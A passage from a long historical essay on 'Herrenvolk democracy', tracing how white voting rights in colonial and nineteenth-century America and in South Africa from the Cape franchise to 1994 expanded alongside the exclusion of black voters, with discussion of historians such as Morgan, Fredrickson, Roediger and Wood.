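In 1723 the Virginia assembly took the vote from free black men and Indians. Richard West, a lawyer advising the Board of Trade in London, objected that he could not see why one freeman should be treated worse than another "meerly upon account of his complexion". Some of these men had earned their freedom and acquired enough property to vote, and nobody had charged them with a crime. The Board took eleven years to ask for an explanation. William Gooch, the lieutenant governor, answered that the assembly had wanted to fix "a perpetual Brand" on free black people after a suspected slave conspiracy (Encyclopedia Virginia, *Denying Free Blacks the Right to Vote*). He added that they needed to learn they would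 never be equal to the descendants of an Englishman, or a freed slave would be apt to think himself as good as his neighbours.

Gooch admitted that so few free black men qualified to vote that the matter was hardly worth notice, so the law can have done little to protect the planters' control of elections. It served to mark who belonged, most clearly for the poorest whites, who owned less property than some free black men. London had the power to overrule the colony but left the law in place despite West's letter.

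### Objections to Morgan

The dates are a problem for any simple version of Morgan's thesis. The main laws defining slavery came between 1662 and 1670, so Bacon's Rebellion of 1676 cannot have caused them. It may have influenced the later laws that raised white servants above slaves, and those laws matter more to his argument.

Planters may not have changed their labour force as suddenly as he supposed, either. The Omohundro Institute's *Publications Overview* (2011) summarises research in which John Coombs went through the surviving county court records. Coombs found a long series of overlapping changes, whose timing depended on a planter's wealth, location and need for workers. Many historians had thought that slaves were unimportant until the mid-1670s and that planters then bought them quickly.

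Bacon was not obviously a friend of the poor, either. *Bacon's Rebellion in Indian Country* (Rice, 2019) quotes the historian Wilcomb Washburn, who asked whether a real "champion of the oppressed" would "limit his benevolence to whites only". Bacon's movement began with a demand for war on Indians, so some of the poor whites who fought for him already held a view of equality that excluded others before the planters promoted it.

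Allen, who wrote a history of racial slavery, disputes Morgan's claim that there were too few free poor whites to matter. In 1676 half of Virginia's working white population were bound labourers, and another eighth were free but owned no property. A century later the two groups together still made up more than 40 per cent. If poor whites had been so few, he argues, the planters would not have needed to win them over with racial privileges. In the West Indies, where whites were scarce, the rulers drew their middle ranks partly from people of African descent. Virginia's rulers had too many poor whites to make them all landowners, so they offered them privileges for being white instead.

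Allen also notes that labouring whites were worse off in Virginia than in New England, where there were far fewer slaves. This is strong evidence against the idea that white equality needed slavery. At most, slavery made the idea of equality easier to promote in a society where a few families owned a great deal.

An early review in The New York Review of Books praised Morgan's book highly but said its last chapter, which connects slavery to republican ideas, needed more proof. *The American Dilemma* (2013), a post on the historians' blog The Junto, nevertheless judges that "broadly speaking, Morgan is right". In his later preface, Morgan puts the claim moderately, writing that the freedom of the free depended on slavery "more than we like to admit", when more than a fifth of the population were slaves.

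### Who counted as a freeman

The Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that all men are created equal. The Constitution of 1787 did not use the word "white" and left each state to decide who could vote. It also counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when it shared out seats in the House of Representatives, so white southerners gained political power from people who could not vote. In 1790 Congress allowed only immigrants who were "free white persons" to become naturalised citizens.

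*Democracy for Whom?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, traces these decisions and argues that the United States was founded as a Herrenvolk democracy. Its main claim is that exclusion was "an intentional choice" that Americans "consistently upheld" against more inclusive alternatives. The exchange between West and Gooch supports part of this, since it shows officials considering a more inclusive rule and rejecting it. But "consistently" seems too strong for the founding. Free black men with enough property could vote in several of the original states, and some of those states took the vote away only decades later.

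North Carolina and Tennessee were among the states that did so. Both gave the vote to "freemen" in their first constitutions, and some free black men voted. Tennessee's constitution of 1834 gave the vote to free white men after six months' residence and excluded nearly all black men. North Carolina's convention of 1835 let voters choose their governor for the first time, and by 66 votes to 61 it disfranchised free black men. The ban covered anyone with a black ancestor within four generations. A century earlier, Gooch had foreseen that some future assembly would have to decide how much black ancestry should disqualify a voter.

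The same thing happened in the North. In 1821 New York replaced its property test for white men with easier conditions, which it soon dropped, but required black men to own $250 of property. In Pennsylvania, William Fogg, a black taxpayer, sued an election official who had turned him away. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 1837, holding that he was not a "freeman" under the state constitution. A new constitution the next year added the word "white" to its voting requirements. Every state that joined the Union after Maine in 1820 and before the Civil War excluded black voters. White men gained in other ways, too, as when Georgia gave them Cherokee land by lottery.

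These changes fit the pattern that Vickery describes, in which democracy among whites grew along with the exclusion of everyone else. The two are plausibly connected. While the vote depended on property, a few black landowners could have it without implying that other black men should. Once reformers argued that a man deserved the vote because he was a man, they had to include black men or explain why not. Southern whites also feared slave revolts. Nat Turner had led one in Virginia in 1831 that killed about 55 white people, and many southerners suspected free black people of helping slaves to organise. This fear could explain the timing in Tennessee and North Carolina, but not in New York.

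### Calhoun, Hammond and Dred Scott

By the mid-nineteenth century, southern politicians openly claimed that slavery made white men equal. In his 1848 *Speech on the Oregon Bill*, Calhoun told the Senate that the South's great division was "not the rich and poor, but white and black", and that all whites belonged to the upper class. He said no poor white man would do certain menial jobs, but he might work in the same field as his own slave or sit at his employer's table. He asked whether the North could say the same.

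James Henry Hammond, also a senator from South Carolina, made the claim about labour more bluntly during a debate on Kansas. In *The 'Mudsill' Theory* (1858), he argued that every society needs a class to do its drudgery, and that this class is "the very mud-sill of society and of political government". A mudsill is the lowest timber of a house. The South, he said, had found "a race inferior to her own" for the purpose. He thought the North had made the mistake of using its own people and then giving them the vote.

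In their speeches, Calhoun respected the white labourer, while Hammond saw northern wage workers as slaves under another name. A poor white southerner might have concluded from Hammond's argument that only his colour kept him out of the mudsill. White men were also not very equal in South Carolina, the state both senators represented. The legislature, rather than the voters, chose the governor and presidential electors until the 1860s, and legislators had to meet a property qualification.

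In 1857 the Supreme Court gave legal authority to the reading of equality that excluded black people. Dred Scott, a slave, had sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live where slavery was illegal. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that no black person descended from slaves could be a citizen of the United States, so Scott could not sue in a federal court. When the country was founded, Taney wrote, whites had regarded black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He presented this as historical fact and interpreted the Constitution accordingly. He admitted that the words "all men" in the Declaration of Independence would seem to cover everyone, but thought it "too clear for dispute" that they were not meant to include black people.

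Justice Benjamin Curtis disputed this in his dissent. He pointed out that free black men had been able to vote in five of the states, including North Carolina, at the time of the Revolution. Some of them had therefore helped to choose the people who adopted the Constitution, and he thought it strange to say that the Constitution was not made for them.

### Herrenvolk democracy and Herrenvolk republicanism

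George Fredrickson, a historian of racism, applied van den Berghe's idea to these arguments in *The Black Image in the White Mind* (1971). He distinguished two kinds of proslavery thought. The first defended a hierarchy in which superior men looked after their dependants. The Virginian George Fitzhugh even argued that slavery was good for labourers of any colour. The second, which Fredrickson called Herrenvolk democracy, promised equality to all whites and presented slavery as its foundation. Politicians had more success with the second kind in states where most white voters owned no slaves.

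Vickery notes that the historian C. Vann Woodward agreed, and that Louis Hartz had argued something similar in 1955. Hartz traced the solidarity of the white South partly to "a democratic spirit enhanced by the slavery on which it rested". On this view, the planters' aristocratic talk mattered less than the democratic politics that kept poorer whites loyal.

David Roediger, a labour historian, proposed "Herrenvolk republicanism" instead in *The Wages of Whiteness* (1991). He studied white workers, mostly in the North, and argued that they cared about more than the vote. American republicans believed that a citizen had to be independent, because a man who relied on a master could not be trusted to vote freely. As more white men worked for wages, this belief threatened their standing, which they defended by insisting that they were different from slaves. They called themselves "hands" or "help"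 rather than servants, and said "boss" instead of "master", though "boss" came from the Dutch word for master. Black people came to stand for dependence, so even a free black man looked like a threat to the republic.

Roediger's version explains why white workers who owned no slaves and lived in states without slavery also cared so much about the racial line, and Fredrickson's does not. It suggests that the excluded gave white people a group to compare themselves with, as well as labour. The title of his book comes from W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued in 1935 that badly paid white workers in the South received a "public and psychological wage" in the form of deference and access to public places. That wage cost employers very little, and Roediger thinks it also turned white workers' anger away from their employers and towards the excluded.

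### How equal white southerners were

In 1860 about a quarter of white families in the slave states owned slaves, down from more than a third in 1830, as prices rose and poorer buyers could no longer afford them. The share was about 31 per cent in the eleven states that seceded, and nearly half in Mississippi and South Carolina. About half of all owners held fewer than five slaves, and roughly one in eight held twenty or more, the usual threshold for calling someone a planter. Other whites also had a stake in slavery because they hired slaves, worked as overseers, or hoped to inherit or buy slaves.

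In *Masterless Men* (2017), Keri Leigh Merritt estimates that about a third of white people in the Deep South owned neither land nor slaves. Competition from slaves kept their wages low and made steady work hard to find. Slaveholders distrusted them because they drank, gambled and traded with slaves, and local authorities jailed them for vagrancy and petty offences. As early as 1705, Virginia's code set a punishment of 39 lashes for anyone who traded with a slave without the owner's permission and could not give security for good behaviour. There were few public schools, and without a secret ballot a poor man's landlord or creditor could find out how he had voted.

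Merritt's evidence counts against taking Calhoun at his word. But poor whites did have legal rights that no slave or free black person had. Most of the men could vote, and a master could not sell their children. A supporter of Fredrickson's view can reply that politicians would not have worked so hard to flatter these men unless their votes mattered. Merritt thinks slaveholders also relied on force and fear, and many slaveholders did worry that poor whites would turn against slavery.

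Hinton Rowan Helper, a white North Carolinian, argued in *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857) that slavery impoverished whites who owned no slaves, and he urged those whites to abolish it. He had no concern for the slaves and wanted black people removed from the country. Southern authorities still treated the book as a danger, and a North Carolina court convicted Daniel Worth, a white minister, of circulating it.

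### Petitions and the mail

Worth's case was part of a wider loss of liberty among whites. In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed large numbers of pamphlets to prominent southerners. A mob in Charleston broke into the post office and burned the pamphlets. The Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, had no legal power to ban them but let southern postmasters hold them back. President Andrew Jackson then asked Congress to outlaw such mailings. Calhoun objected that this would give the federal government too much power, and proposed instead that postmasters obey each state's laws. Congress passed neither plan, and in 1836 made it an offence for postmasters to detain mail. Southern postmasters kept doing so, usually without punishment.

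The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government. When thousands of northerners asked Congress to end slavery in the District of Columbia, the House of Representatives adopted a gag rule. From May 1836 it set aside every petition about slavery without discussion, and from 1840 it refused to receive them at all. In 1837, after John Quincy Adams, a former president serving in the House, asked how to deal with a petition that appeared to come from slaves, the House resolved that slaves had no right to petition. Adams fought the gag rule for eight years and got it repealed in December 1844.

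Keeping the line between whites and slaves in place therefore required whites to give up some of the rights that set them apart. A white man in Charleston could vote, but he wasn't free to read what he liked about slavery or to argue against it. The rules also led many northerners who cared little about slaves to see slaveholders as a threat to their own right to petition. These northerners were defending rights among equals, but slaves benefited because slaveholders were attacking the rights of both groups.

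### Reconstruction

The Civil War ended slavery, and about 180,000 black men helped by serving in the Union army. In March 1864 Abraham Lincoln privately suggested to the governor of Louisiana that some black men might vote, "especially those who have fought gallantly in our ranks". As in Athens, military service gave excluded men a claim to political rights when the state needed soldiers, and in the United States that claim led further than it had in Athens after 403 BC.

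In 1867 Congress put ten southern states under military rule and required them to let black men vote. About 700,000 registered. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) made everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, which overturned Taney's ruling, and the Fifteenth (1870) barred states from denying the vote because of race. Over the following years about 2,000 black men held public office in the South, sixteen of them in Congress.

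Northerners had mixed motives for extending equal rights to black southerners. Some Republicans had argued for equal rights for decades, but the party also needed black votes to win southern elections. Voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota rejected black suffrage for their own states in 1865, and Ohio's did so in 1867, so the northern public was readier to impose equality on the South than to accept it at home. Black southerners' rights depended on the army and on northern voters' willingness to keep funding it.

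White southerners fought back through groups such as the Ku Klux Klan, which murdered black voters and officeholders. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, armed whites killed dozens of black men, many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors won convictions, but the Supreme Court threw them out in 1876, partly because it read the Fourteenth Amendment as a limit on states, not private persons. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the last troops guarding Republican state governments in the South, and those governments fell.

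### Disfranchisement

Black southerners kept voting in large numbers through the 1880s, despite fraud and violence. In the 1890s the Populists, a party of indebted farmers, further alarmed white Democrats when some Populists sought black votes. In North Carolina an alliance of Populists and Republicans won control of the legislature in 1894. Democrats won it back in 1898 with a campaign for white supremacy, and an armed white mob overthrew the elected government of Wilmington, the state's largest city. As in 1676, poor whites and black people had joined forces, and the victors responded by enforcing racial divisions more strictly.

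Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to pay a poll tax of two dollars and to read a passage of the constitution or explain it to an official's satisfaction. The text did not mention race, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1898. Other southern states adopted similar rules in the two decades after 1890. Louisiana, which rewrote its constitution in 1898, had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Black voters had been a majority in 26 of its parishes, but in none by 1900.

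The rules also took votes from whites. Louisiana exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, but they had only a few months in 1898 to use the exemption, and white registration fell by tens of thousands. The politician Carter Glass told Virginia's constitutional convention that discrimination "is precisely what we propose", and votes for president in the state fell from about 264,000 in 1900 to about 130,000 in 1904. Alabama's poll tax accumulated for every year a man failed to pay it. The historian Glenn Feldman reports an estimate that by the early 1940s the state's rules shut out about 600,000 whites and 520,000 black people. Whites were the majority, so they lost a much smaller share of their voters.

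Historians disagree about how far the disfranchisement of whites was intended. J. Morgan Kousser argued in 1974 that Democratic leaders wanted to be rid of poor white voters, who had supported their opponents. Feldman finds that many poor whites in Alabama voted for the new constitution anyway, apparently because they cared more about excluding black people than about the risk to themselves. Both may be right, and in either case a method the in-group adopted against outsiders also disfranchised many of its own weaker members, whose race did not get them their votes back. The resulting one-party South was democratic for fewer and fewer whites.

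### The Voting Rights Act

Black southerners regained the vote mainly through their own organising and federal power to overrule the states. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down the all-white primaries in which Democrats chose candidates who were certain to win. In March 1965 television audiences across the country saw state troopers in Selma, Alabama, beat people marching for the vote. That summer Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended literacy tests in most of the South, let federal examiners register voters, and required the states with the worst records to get federal approval before changing their election rules.

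In Mississippi, about 7 per cent of eligible black people were on the rolls before the Voting Rights Act, and about 60 per cent were two years later. Many white people supported the change because they were horrified by what they saw in Selma. The government was also embarrassed abroad, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for the friendship of newly independent African countries, and millions of black people had moved to northern states where politicians needed their votes. Like the Coloured population of the Cape in 1828, black southerners had found allies who could make the stronger group give way, but in the United States many black people in the North could also vote for those allies.

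Poor whites also benefited. The Twenty-fourth Amendment had ended poll taxes in federal elections in 1964, and the Supreme Court abolished them in state elections in 1966. Annie Harper, a black woman from Virginia, had helped bring the case against a tax of $1.50 a year. The requirement of federal approval lasted until 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states it covered. Within hours, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked.

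## South Africa: white democracy from Union to 1994

The Cape Colony's constitution of 1853 gave the vote to any man, whatever his colour, who had property worth £25 or earned £50 a year. These requirements at first let some black men vote, whereas property and literacy tests in the American South kept black men from voting. Over the next century white politicians dismantled the Cape system in stages, several of which also made it easier for whites to vote.

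### The Cape franchise

Some of the politicians who set up the Cape franchise seem to have believed that racial distinctions in law were unjust. William Porter, the attorney general, gave worried whites a more practical reason. He said he would "rather meet the Hottentot at the hustings" than in the wilds with a gun ("Hottentot" was the colonists' name for the Khoikhoi). He argued that denying such men a constitutional way to fight their battles would encourage them to find another. This was a real concern, because some Khoikhoi had rebelled only two years earlier.

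Few Africans registered to vote at first. When more registered in the 1870s and 1880s, white politicians in the Eastern Cape began changing the voting qualifications. An 1887 law stopped counting land that Africans held in common under tribal tenure. Xhosa politicians called it "sew up the mouth" and organised registration drives that brought the number of African voters back to its earlier level by 1891. In 1892 Cecil Rhodes, the prime minister, raised the property requirement to £75 and added a literacy test. Some poor whites also lost the vote, but the law affected a much larger share of black voters. By 1908, African and Coloured men made up 22,784 of the Cape's 152,221 voters, or about 15 per cent.

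### The settlement of 1909

In 1910 the Cape united with Natal and the two former Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, where only white men could vote. John X. Merriman, the Cape's prime minister, tried to extend the Cape's franchise to the whole country, but the other governments refused. Under the compromise, each province kept its own voting rules and only whites could sit in the Union Parliament.

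Under the South Africa Act, which the British Parliament passed in 1909, the new Union Parliament could disqualify the Cape's black voters on grounds of race only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. Hansard (1909), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that some members doubted this protection. Ramsay MacDonald, a Labour MP, called the rule "no safeguard at all". He calculated that if the other three provinces voted for disfranchisement, its supporters would need only nine votes from the Cape.

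Keir Hardie, also of the Labour Party, asked why the Act did not protect the few black and Indian voters in Natal. He said the Cape's black voters were fairly strong and could look after themselves, while those in Natal were weak. The attorney general, Sir William Robson, replied that Natal had too few such voters for anyone to bother attacking them, while the Cape's were numerous enough to influence policy and so might need protection. On this reasoning, the Act protected people who already had some political power but not those who had almost none.

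Other speakers were confident that it would never matter. Sir Gilbert Parker, a Conservative, told the Commons that history showed "the franchise once given is never taken away", and gave the United States as his example, although Southern states had spent the previous two decades taking it away from Black voters. The government in London also kept the power to refuse royal assent, and according to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, an early treatise on the self-governing colonies, Lord Crewe indicated that it might use this power against a disfranchising bill. The government never did so, and by the mid-1930s South Africa had full control over its own laws.

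### Votes for white women and poor white men

J. B. M. Hertzog, who led the Afrikaner National Party and became prime minister in 1924, wanted to abolish the Cape's African vote. In a 1925 speech he claimed that African voters controlled 12 of the province's 51 seats. They usually supported his opponents, so he had a partisan motive as well as a racial one. But he could not get a two-thirds majority, so in 1930 his government enfranchised white women instead.

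The 1909 settlement allowed this approach. Philip Snowden, another Labour MP, had asked during the debate whether a bill for women's suffrage would need a two-thirds majority, and Robson had said that it would not. The Act stopped an ordinary majority from removing voters from the roll because of race, but it did not limit how many white voters a majority could add. The women's suffrage bill passed its third reading by a majority of 39, according to *Votes for Women* (1930), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian.

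Lacey (1979), in *Land, Labour and African Affairs 1924-1934*, reproduces figures that show the effect. The Cape had 15,780 African voters in 1929, or 7.5 per cent of its electorate, and 12,271 in 1931, or 3.1 per cent. In the Union as a whole, the African share fell from 3.5 per cent to 1.4. The new white women voters alone would have cut the Cape share to about 4 per cent. Most of the remaining fall came from the removal of African men from the voters' roll.

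The main suffrage organisation, whose roughly 4,000 members were all white, went along with the government. It had asked for votes for women on the same terms as men, which in the Cape would have included a few black women. Walker describes in *The women's suffrage movement* how it gave up this demand in the 1920s because its members did not want to wait. One witness before a parliamentary committee, asked whether she favoured votes for all women, answered "As a woman, sir, yes", but thought that as a South African she should settle for votes for European women. Lady Rose Innes, another suffragist, spoke of taking "the half-loaf" and hoped that the rest might come later, which it did in 1994.

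In 1931 Parliament removed the property and education tests for white men, which added about 10,000 voters. Black men still had to pass these tests, and officials began to apply them more strictly. The old law gave the vote to a man who earned at least £50 over twelve months. According to Archibald Linton, a former provincial councillor who had registered voters in the Eastern Cape for thirty years, officials now also required certificates from employers showing that the man had worked for eleven of those months, so a man who had earned £200 in ten months lost his vote. Another new law let magistrates charge costs to a voter who failed to defend his place on the roll. Linton called the certificates "administrative chicanery". The minister, J. H. Hofmeyr, answered that officials were merely carrying out an order of 1853. By 1933 there were 10,776 African voters, about a third fewer than in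 1929.

### Separate rolls

Hertzog got his two-thirds majority after his party merged with that of his main rival, Jan Smuts, in 1934. Two years later Parliament took Africans off the common roll, by 169 votes to 11, according to the press report *Native Franchise*. Hofmeyr, who had defended the stricter registration rules three years earlier, voted against the bill. African voters in the Cape could now elect three white members to the lower house, on a separate roll. A new council, partly elected by Africans, could discuss laws that affected them but had no power to block legislation.

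Lacey points out that the government's case against the African vote had changed completely by 1936. In 1926 Hertzog warned that the vote threatened civil war or the ruin of European civilisation. In 1936 opponents of the vote argued that it was so weak that Africans would lose nothing by giving it up. The measures of 1930 and 1931 had done much to weaken it, and the later argument helped to finish the attack on the vote that the earlier one had started.

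Hertzog did not want to disfranchise Coloured men. As Vickery notes, he saw them as allies against Africans and even proposed giving them the vote in other provinces. Other leaders of his party disagreed, and their view prevailed after the National Party won the 1948 election on a programme of apartheid ("apartness"). In 1951 the government used an ordinary majority in Parliament to pass a law putting Coloured voters on a separate roll. The highest court struck this down because the 1909 Act required a two-thirds majority, and then struck down a second law that would have made Parliament the final court. In 1955 the government nearly doubled the size of the Senate and filled it with supporters to get the majority it needed. The court, which the government had also enlarged, accepted the result.

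The National Party had meanwhile given six seats in Parliament to the whites of South West Africa, now Namibia, and won all of them in 1950. In 1958, the year Coloured voters first elected their four separate white representatives, the party lowered the voting age for whites from 21 to 18. Parliament abolished the African seats effective 1960 and the Coloured seats effective 1970.

### Who paid for white equality

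Wealth was very unequal among white South Africans in the early twentieth century. An inquiry in 1932 estimated that some 300,000 whites, out of about 1.8 million, were very poor. Most were Afrikaners who had left the land and were looking for work in towns. Employers could hire Africans for much less, so a white man could have the vote and still not find a job at a wage he would accept.

The conflict was sharpest in the gold mines. In 1922 the owners planned to give Africans some jobs that white miners held, and the white miners went on strike. Smuts, then prime minister, sent in the army and the air force, and Lacey puts the number of dead at between 150 and 230. White workers turned against Smuts in the 1924 election, when the Labour Party helped Hertzog into power. In 1926 Hertzog's government passed a law that reserved certain skilled mining jobs for whites and Coloureds, after a court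 had ruled earlier regulations with a similar purpose invalid.

Hertzog also ordered government departments to replace "uncivilised" labour with "civilised" labour wherever practicable. *The Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa* (Nattrass and Seekings, 2010) quotes the circular, which defined civilised workers as those who lived at a standard that Europeans would normally find tolerable. The definition did not mention race, but African workers would usually fail it, largely because employers paid them so little. Higher tariffs helped private manufacturers who hired whites. From 1928 the state paid old-age pensions to poor whites and Coloureds but not to Africans. During the Depression, perhaps one white male worker in twelve had a job on a public relief scheme, while manufacturers mostly laid off Africans.

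White workers benefited from these policies. In the 1920s, skilled workers on the Witwatersrand, the main mining area, earned about five times as much as unskilled workers, compared with at most one and a half times as much in Britain. A white bricklayer on the Witwatersrand earned nearly twice as much as one in London. Even after allowing for higher prices, skilled white workers were about a third better off than Londoners. In the gold mines, whites earned about ten times as much as Africans for most of the interwar period, even when the Africans' food and lodging are counted as pay.

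It is less obvious that African workers bore the whole cost. Mine owners would have preferred to hire fewer whites, so they paid part of it too. But the price of gold was fixed, and mining deep, low-grade ore left little room for higher costs. The economic historian Charles Feinstein calculated that doubling African miners' wages would have cut dividends and taxes by almost two-thirds. Nattrass and Seekings add that the mines could have paid Africans more if they had been able to spend less on whites. They also note that African wages were not especially low by world standards at the time, so much of the pay gap came from whites' unusually high pay.

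The economist Francis Wilson (1972), in *Labour in the South African Gold Mines 1911–1969*, found that black miners' real wages were probably lower in 1969 than in 1911. Daily Maverick's obituary *A heart on fire, with a mind on ice* gives his figures, at 1938 prices, as R72 a year in 1911 and R71 in 1966. White miners received all the benefit of rising productivity over the period. The mining companies had agreed among themselves to limit black wages, and black miners had no vote and no recognised union with which to resist. Most of them lived apart from their families. Wilson, in *Quotes from 'Migrant Labour in South Africa'*, calculated that only about one in a hundred of the 367,400 black workers on the gold mines could legally qualify for family housing.

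The land laws helped to supply this labour. The Natives Land Act of 1913 reserved about 7 per cent of the country for Africans and barred them from buying or renting land elsewhere. Hertzog later wanted to evict Africans from unoccupied state land to make room for landless whites and to force the evicted people to work for white farmers. In 1917, however, the highest court ruled that the Land Act did not apply in the Cape, because owning land was one way a man could qualify for the vote, and the vote had special protection. African men's right to vote therefore protected their right to buy land. Parliament ended both rights in 1936, when it passed a law that closed most of the Cape to African buyers and promised to enlarge the reserves to about 13 per cent of the country.

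Pass laws controlled where Africans could go. From 1923 towns could register African workers' contracts and expel people without work. An African worker who left his job before his contract ended could go to prison. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests or prosecutions under the pass laws and related controls between 1916 and 1984.

### Membership by law

Because so many rights depended on race, the state needed to decide each person's race. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to classify everyone as white, Coloured or "native" (African), and later rules treated Indians as a branch of the Coloured group. The Act defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, but it excluded anyone who looked white and was generally accepted as Coloured. Officials could therefore consider a person's friends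 and neighbours, and some judged people by whether a pencil pushed into their hair would fall out.

Athens had no reliable list of citizens, so a litigant with enough friends might pass as one. South Africa had a national register that recorded race, but a person's classification could still change, in either direction. Sandra Laing was born to white parents in 1955 but had dark skin and tightly curled hair. When she was ten, officials reclassified her as Coloured and police removed her from her white school. Her parents fought the decision, and she became legally white again after Parliament changed the law in 1967 to give more weight to descent. In the 1980s, hundreds of people a year successfully applied to change race, most of them from Coloured to white.

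The government later tried to end South African citizenship for all Africans. A 1970 law made every African a citizen of one of ten "homelands", which the government had carved out of the old reserves, even if he had never been there. The government then declared four of them independent, and their citizens lost their South African nationality. No other country recognised their independence. If the plan had succeeded, South Africa would have become a democracy with universal suffrage, but only because its black majority would have been made foreigners.

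### The opening of 1983

In November 1983 white voters approved a new constitution by 66 per cent to 34. It gave Coloureds and Indians their own chambers in Parliament but gave Africans, about three-quarters of the population, no representation. The white chamber had 178 seats, the Coloured chamber 85 and the Indian chamber 45. Each chamber managed its group's "own affairs", such as schools and housing. When the chambers disagreed on other matters, a council with a white majority decided.

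P. W. Botha, who led the government, was returning to Hertzog's idea that Coloured people could be allies. Many of the people he hoped to win over refused to vote, and in 1989 turnout was 18 per cent for the Coloured chamber and 23 per cent for the Indian one. The reform also provoked opponents of apartheid to form the United Democratic Front, which helped to organise the township revolt of 1984 to 1986. Some whites thought the reform went too far, and a group of National Party members had already left in 1982 to form the Conservative Party, which became the main opposition in 1987.

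### The referendum and the settlement

F. W. de Klerk replaced Botha in 1989. In February 1990 he legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement, and released its leader Nelson Mandela after 27 years in prison. White voters had not given him a clear mandate for this. In the September 1989 election the National Party had won 48 per cent of the vote, the Conservatives 31.5, and the liberal Democratic Party 20. When the Conservatives won a by-election in a safe National Party seat in February 1992, de Klerk called a referendum and promised to resign if he lost.

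In the referendum of 17 March 1992, 68.7 per cent of white voters supported F. W. de Klerk on a turnout of 85 per cent. The Conservatives campaigned for a No vote, which won 31.3 per cent, almost exactly their share in the 1989 election. So most voters probably followed the party they already supported, which suggests that the decisive change had happened among the leaders.

The ballot question was whether voters supported continuing a reform process aimed at negotiating a new constitution. De Klerk promised to share power, and many who voted Yes expected whites to keep some kind of veto. He also warned that a No vote would have serious consequences, including renewed sanctions. South Africa's cricketers were playing in their first World Cup that month, and a No vote would probably have returned the country to sporting isolation. The result is good evidence that most whites preferred negotiation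 to continued conflict, but weaker evidence that they accepted majority rule.

The final settlement guaranteed the larger minority parties a place in the cabinet for five years, protected civil servants' jobs and pensions, and put a right to property in the constitution, but it gave whites no veto. In April 1994 the ANC won 63 per cent of the vote in the first election open to all adults.

### Why whites gave up their monopoly

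In *Forging Democracy from Below*, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood compares South Africa with El Salvador and argues that popular revolt brought democracy to both. She starts with how the rich made their money. South African employers relied on the state to keep labour cheap through pass laws and bans on black unions. A majority government would repeal those laws, which gave employers an economic reason to oppose majority rule in addition to their fear that it would tax them.

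Mass resistance changed this calculation. Black workers struck in large numbers in the early 1970s, and in 1976 police shot schoolchildren in Soweto, which set off protests across the country. The government responded with repression and some reforms, including legal black unions, which soon demanded political rights as well as better pay. After the revolt of 1984 to 1986, it arrested tens of thousands of people. This contained the resistance without ending it, and brought tougher sanctions. By then the old system cost businesses more than it earned them, and executives began meeting the ANC in exile and pressing the government to negotiate.

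Wood argues that a bargain was possible because white owners needed workers and black workers needed jobs, so both would gain once strikes, boycotts and sabotage stopped. The ANC accepted a market economy and the existing distribution of wealth, and the owners accepted elections.

Wood's account explains business leaders better than ordinary white voters. By her own description, the public services that poorer whites enjoyed depended on political control over black labour, so these whites had much to lose, and many of them voted for the Conservative Party. But by the 1980s most whites no longer needed the job colour bar, because the state had spent decades educating them and they held skilled and office jobs that they could expect to keep under a majority government. Nattrass and Seekings similarly argue that inequality came to depend less on racial laws and more on class. This made it easier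 for whites to give up the laws, since they could keep most of the benefits.

Sanctions did real damage, especially in 1985, when foreign banks refused to renew their loans and the government had to suspend repayments. But banks and foreign governments acted because of the revolt and how the government was suppressing it, so sanctions are hard to separate from Wood's explanation.

The economy's need for labour is often given as a separate cause, but it gave black workers political influence only after they had organised and could withhold their work. The mines and farms had needed black labour since before Union, and for most of that time the need had led to pass laws and prison sentences. By the 1970s employers were short of skilled workers, and the pass laws made it harder to train a settled workforce. The government repealed those laws in 1986.

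Whites fell from about a fifth of the population at Union to about a seventh in 1990, which left proportionally fewer of them to run the army, the police and a growing bureaucracy. This made minority rule steadily harder to sustain, but the decline was too gradual to explain why the government acted in 1990. The end of the Cold War explains the timing better. De Klerk mentioned the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in the speech that legalised the ANC. The Soviet Union could no longer support the ANC as it had, and the government had less reason to fear that an ANC victory would bring in a communist state.

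Some whites opposed apartheid because it was wrong. For thirteen years, Helen Suzman was the only member of Parliament from the anti-apartheid Progressive Party. In 1986 the Dutch Reformed Church, to which most Afrikaner politicians belonged, stopped teaching that the Bible justified apartheid. This probably made the end of apartheid easier for its members to accept. But moral opposition alone had not won an election since 1948, and the liberals still had only a fifth of the white vote in 1989. The historical record much better supports the view that whites began negotiating because the old system had become too damaging to them.

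Guarantees then made it safer for white leaders to finish giving up power. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the settlement as partly a deal with the white economic elite, in which the new leaders promised to respect property and the old elite accepted economic change that would bring in black owners. The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo call such arrangements "elite-biased democracy", meaning free elections with rules that protect those who did well under the old regime. According to a Daily Maverick discussion of their book, the term does not fit South Africa precisely. The new government planned to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland to black South Africans within five years, but managed only a small fraction of that.

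### Rhodesia

Rhodesia's small white minority kept a franchise like the Cape's for much longer. The colony's voting rules descended from those Rhodes had introduced in the Cape and did not mention race, but its white legislators could keep Africans out by raising the financial requirements. In 1951 they raised the income requirement to £240 a year, far more than most Africans earned, and in the early 1950s only a few hundred Africans were on the voters' roll.

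Some South African liberals had recommended the same method. Lacey quotes O. D. Schreiner and W. H. Ramsbottom, who pointed out that whites could always raise the qualifications if black voters became too numerous, and thought this "the least unsatisfactory method of retaining power". South Africa had too many poor whites for the method to be attractive, since any test high enough to exclude most Africans would also have excluded some of the National Party's own supporters. Rhodesia's whites were fewer and mostly better off, so a wealth test would exclude few of them.

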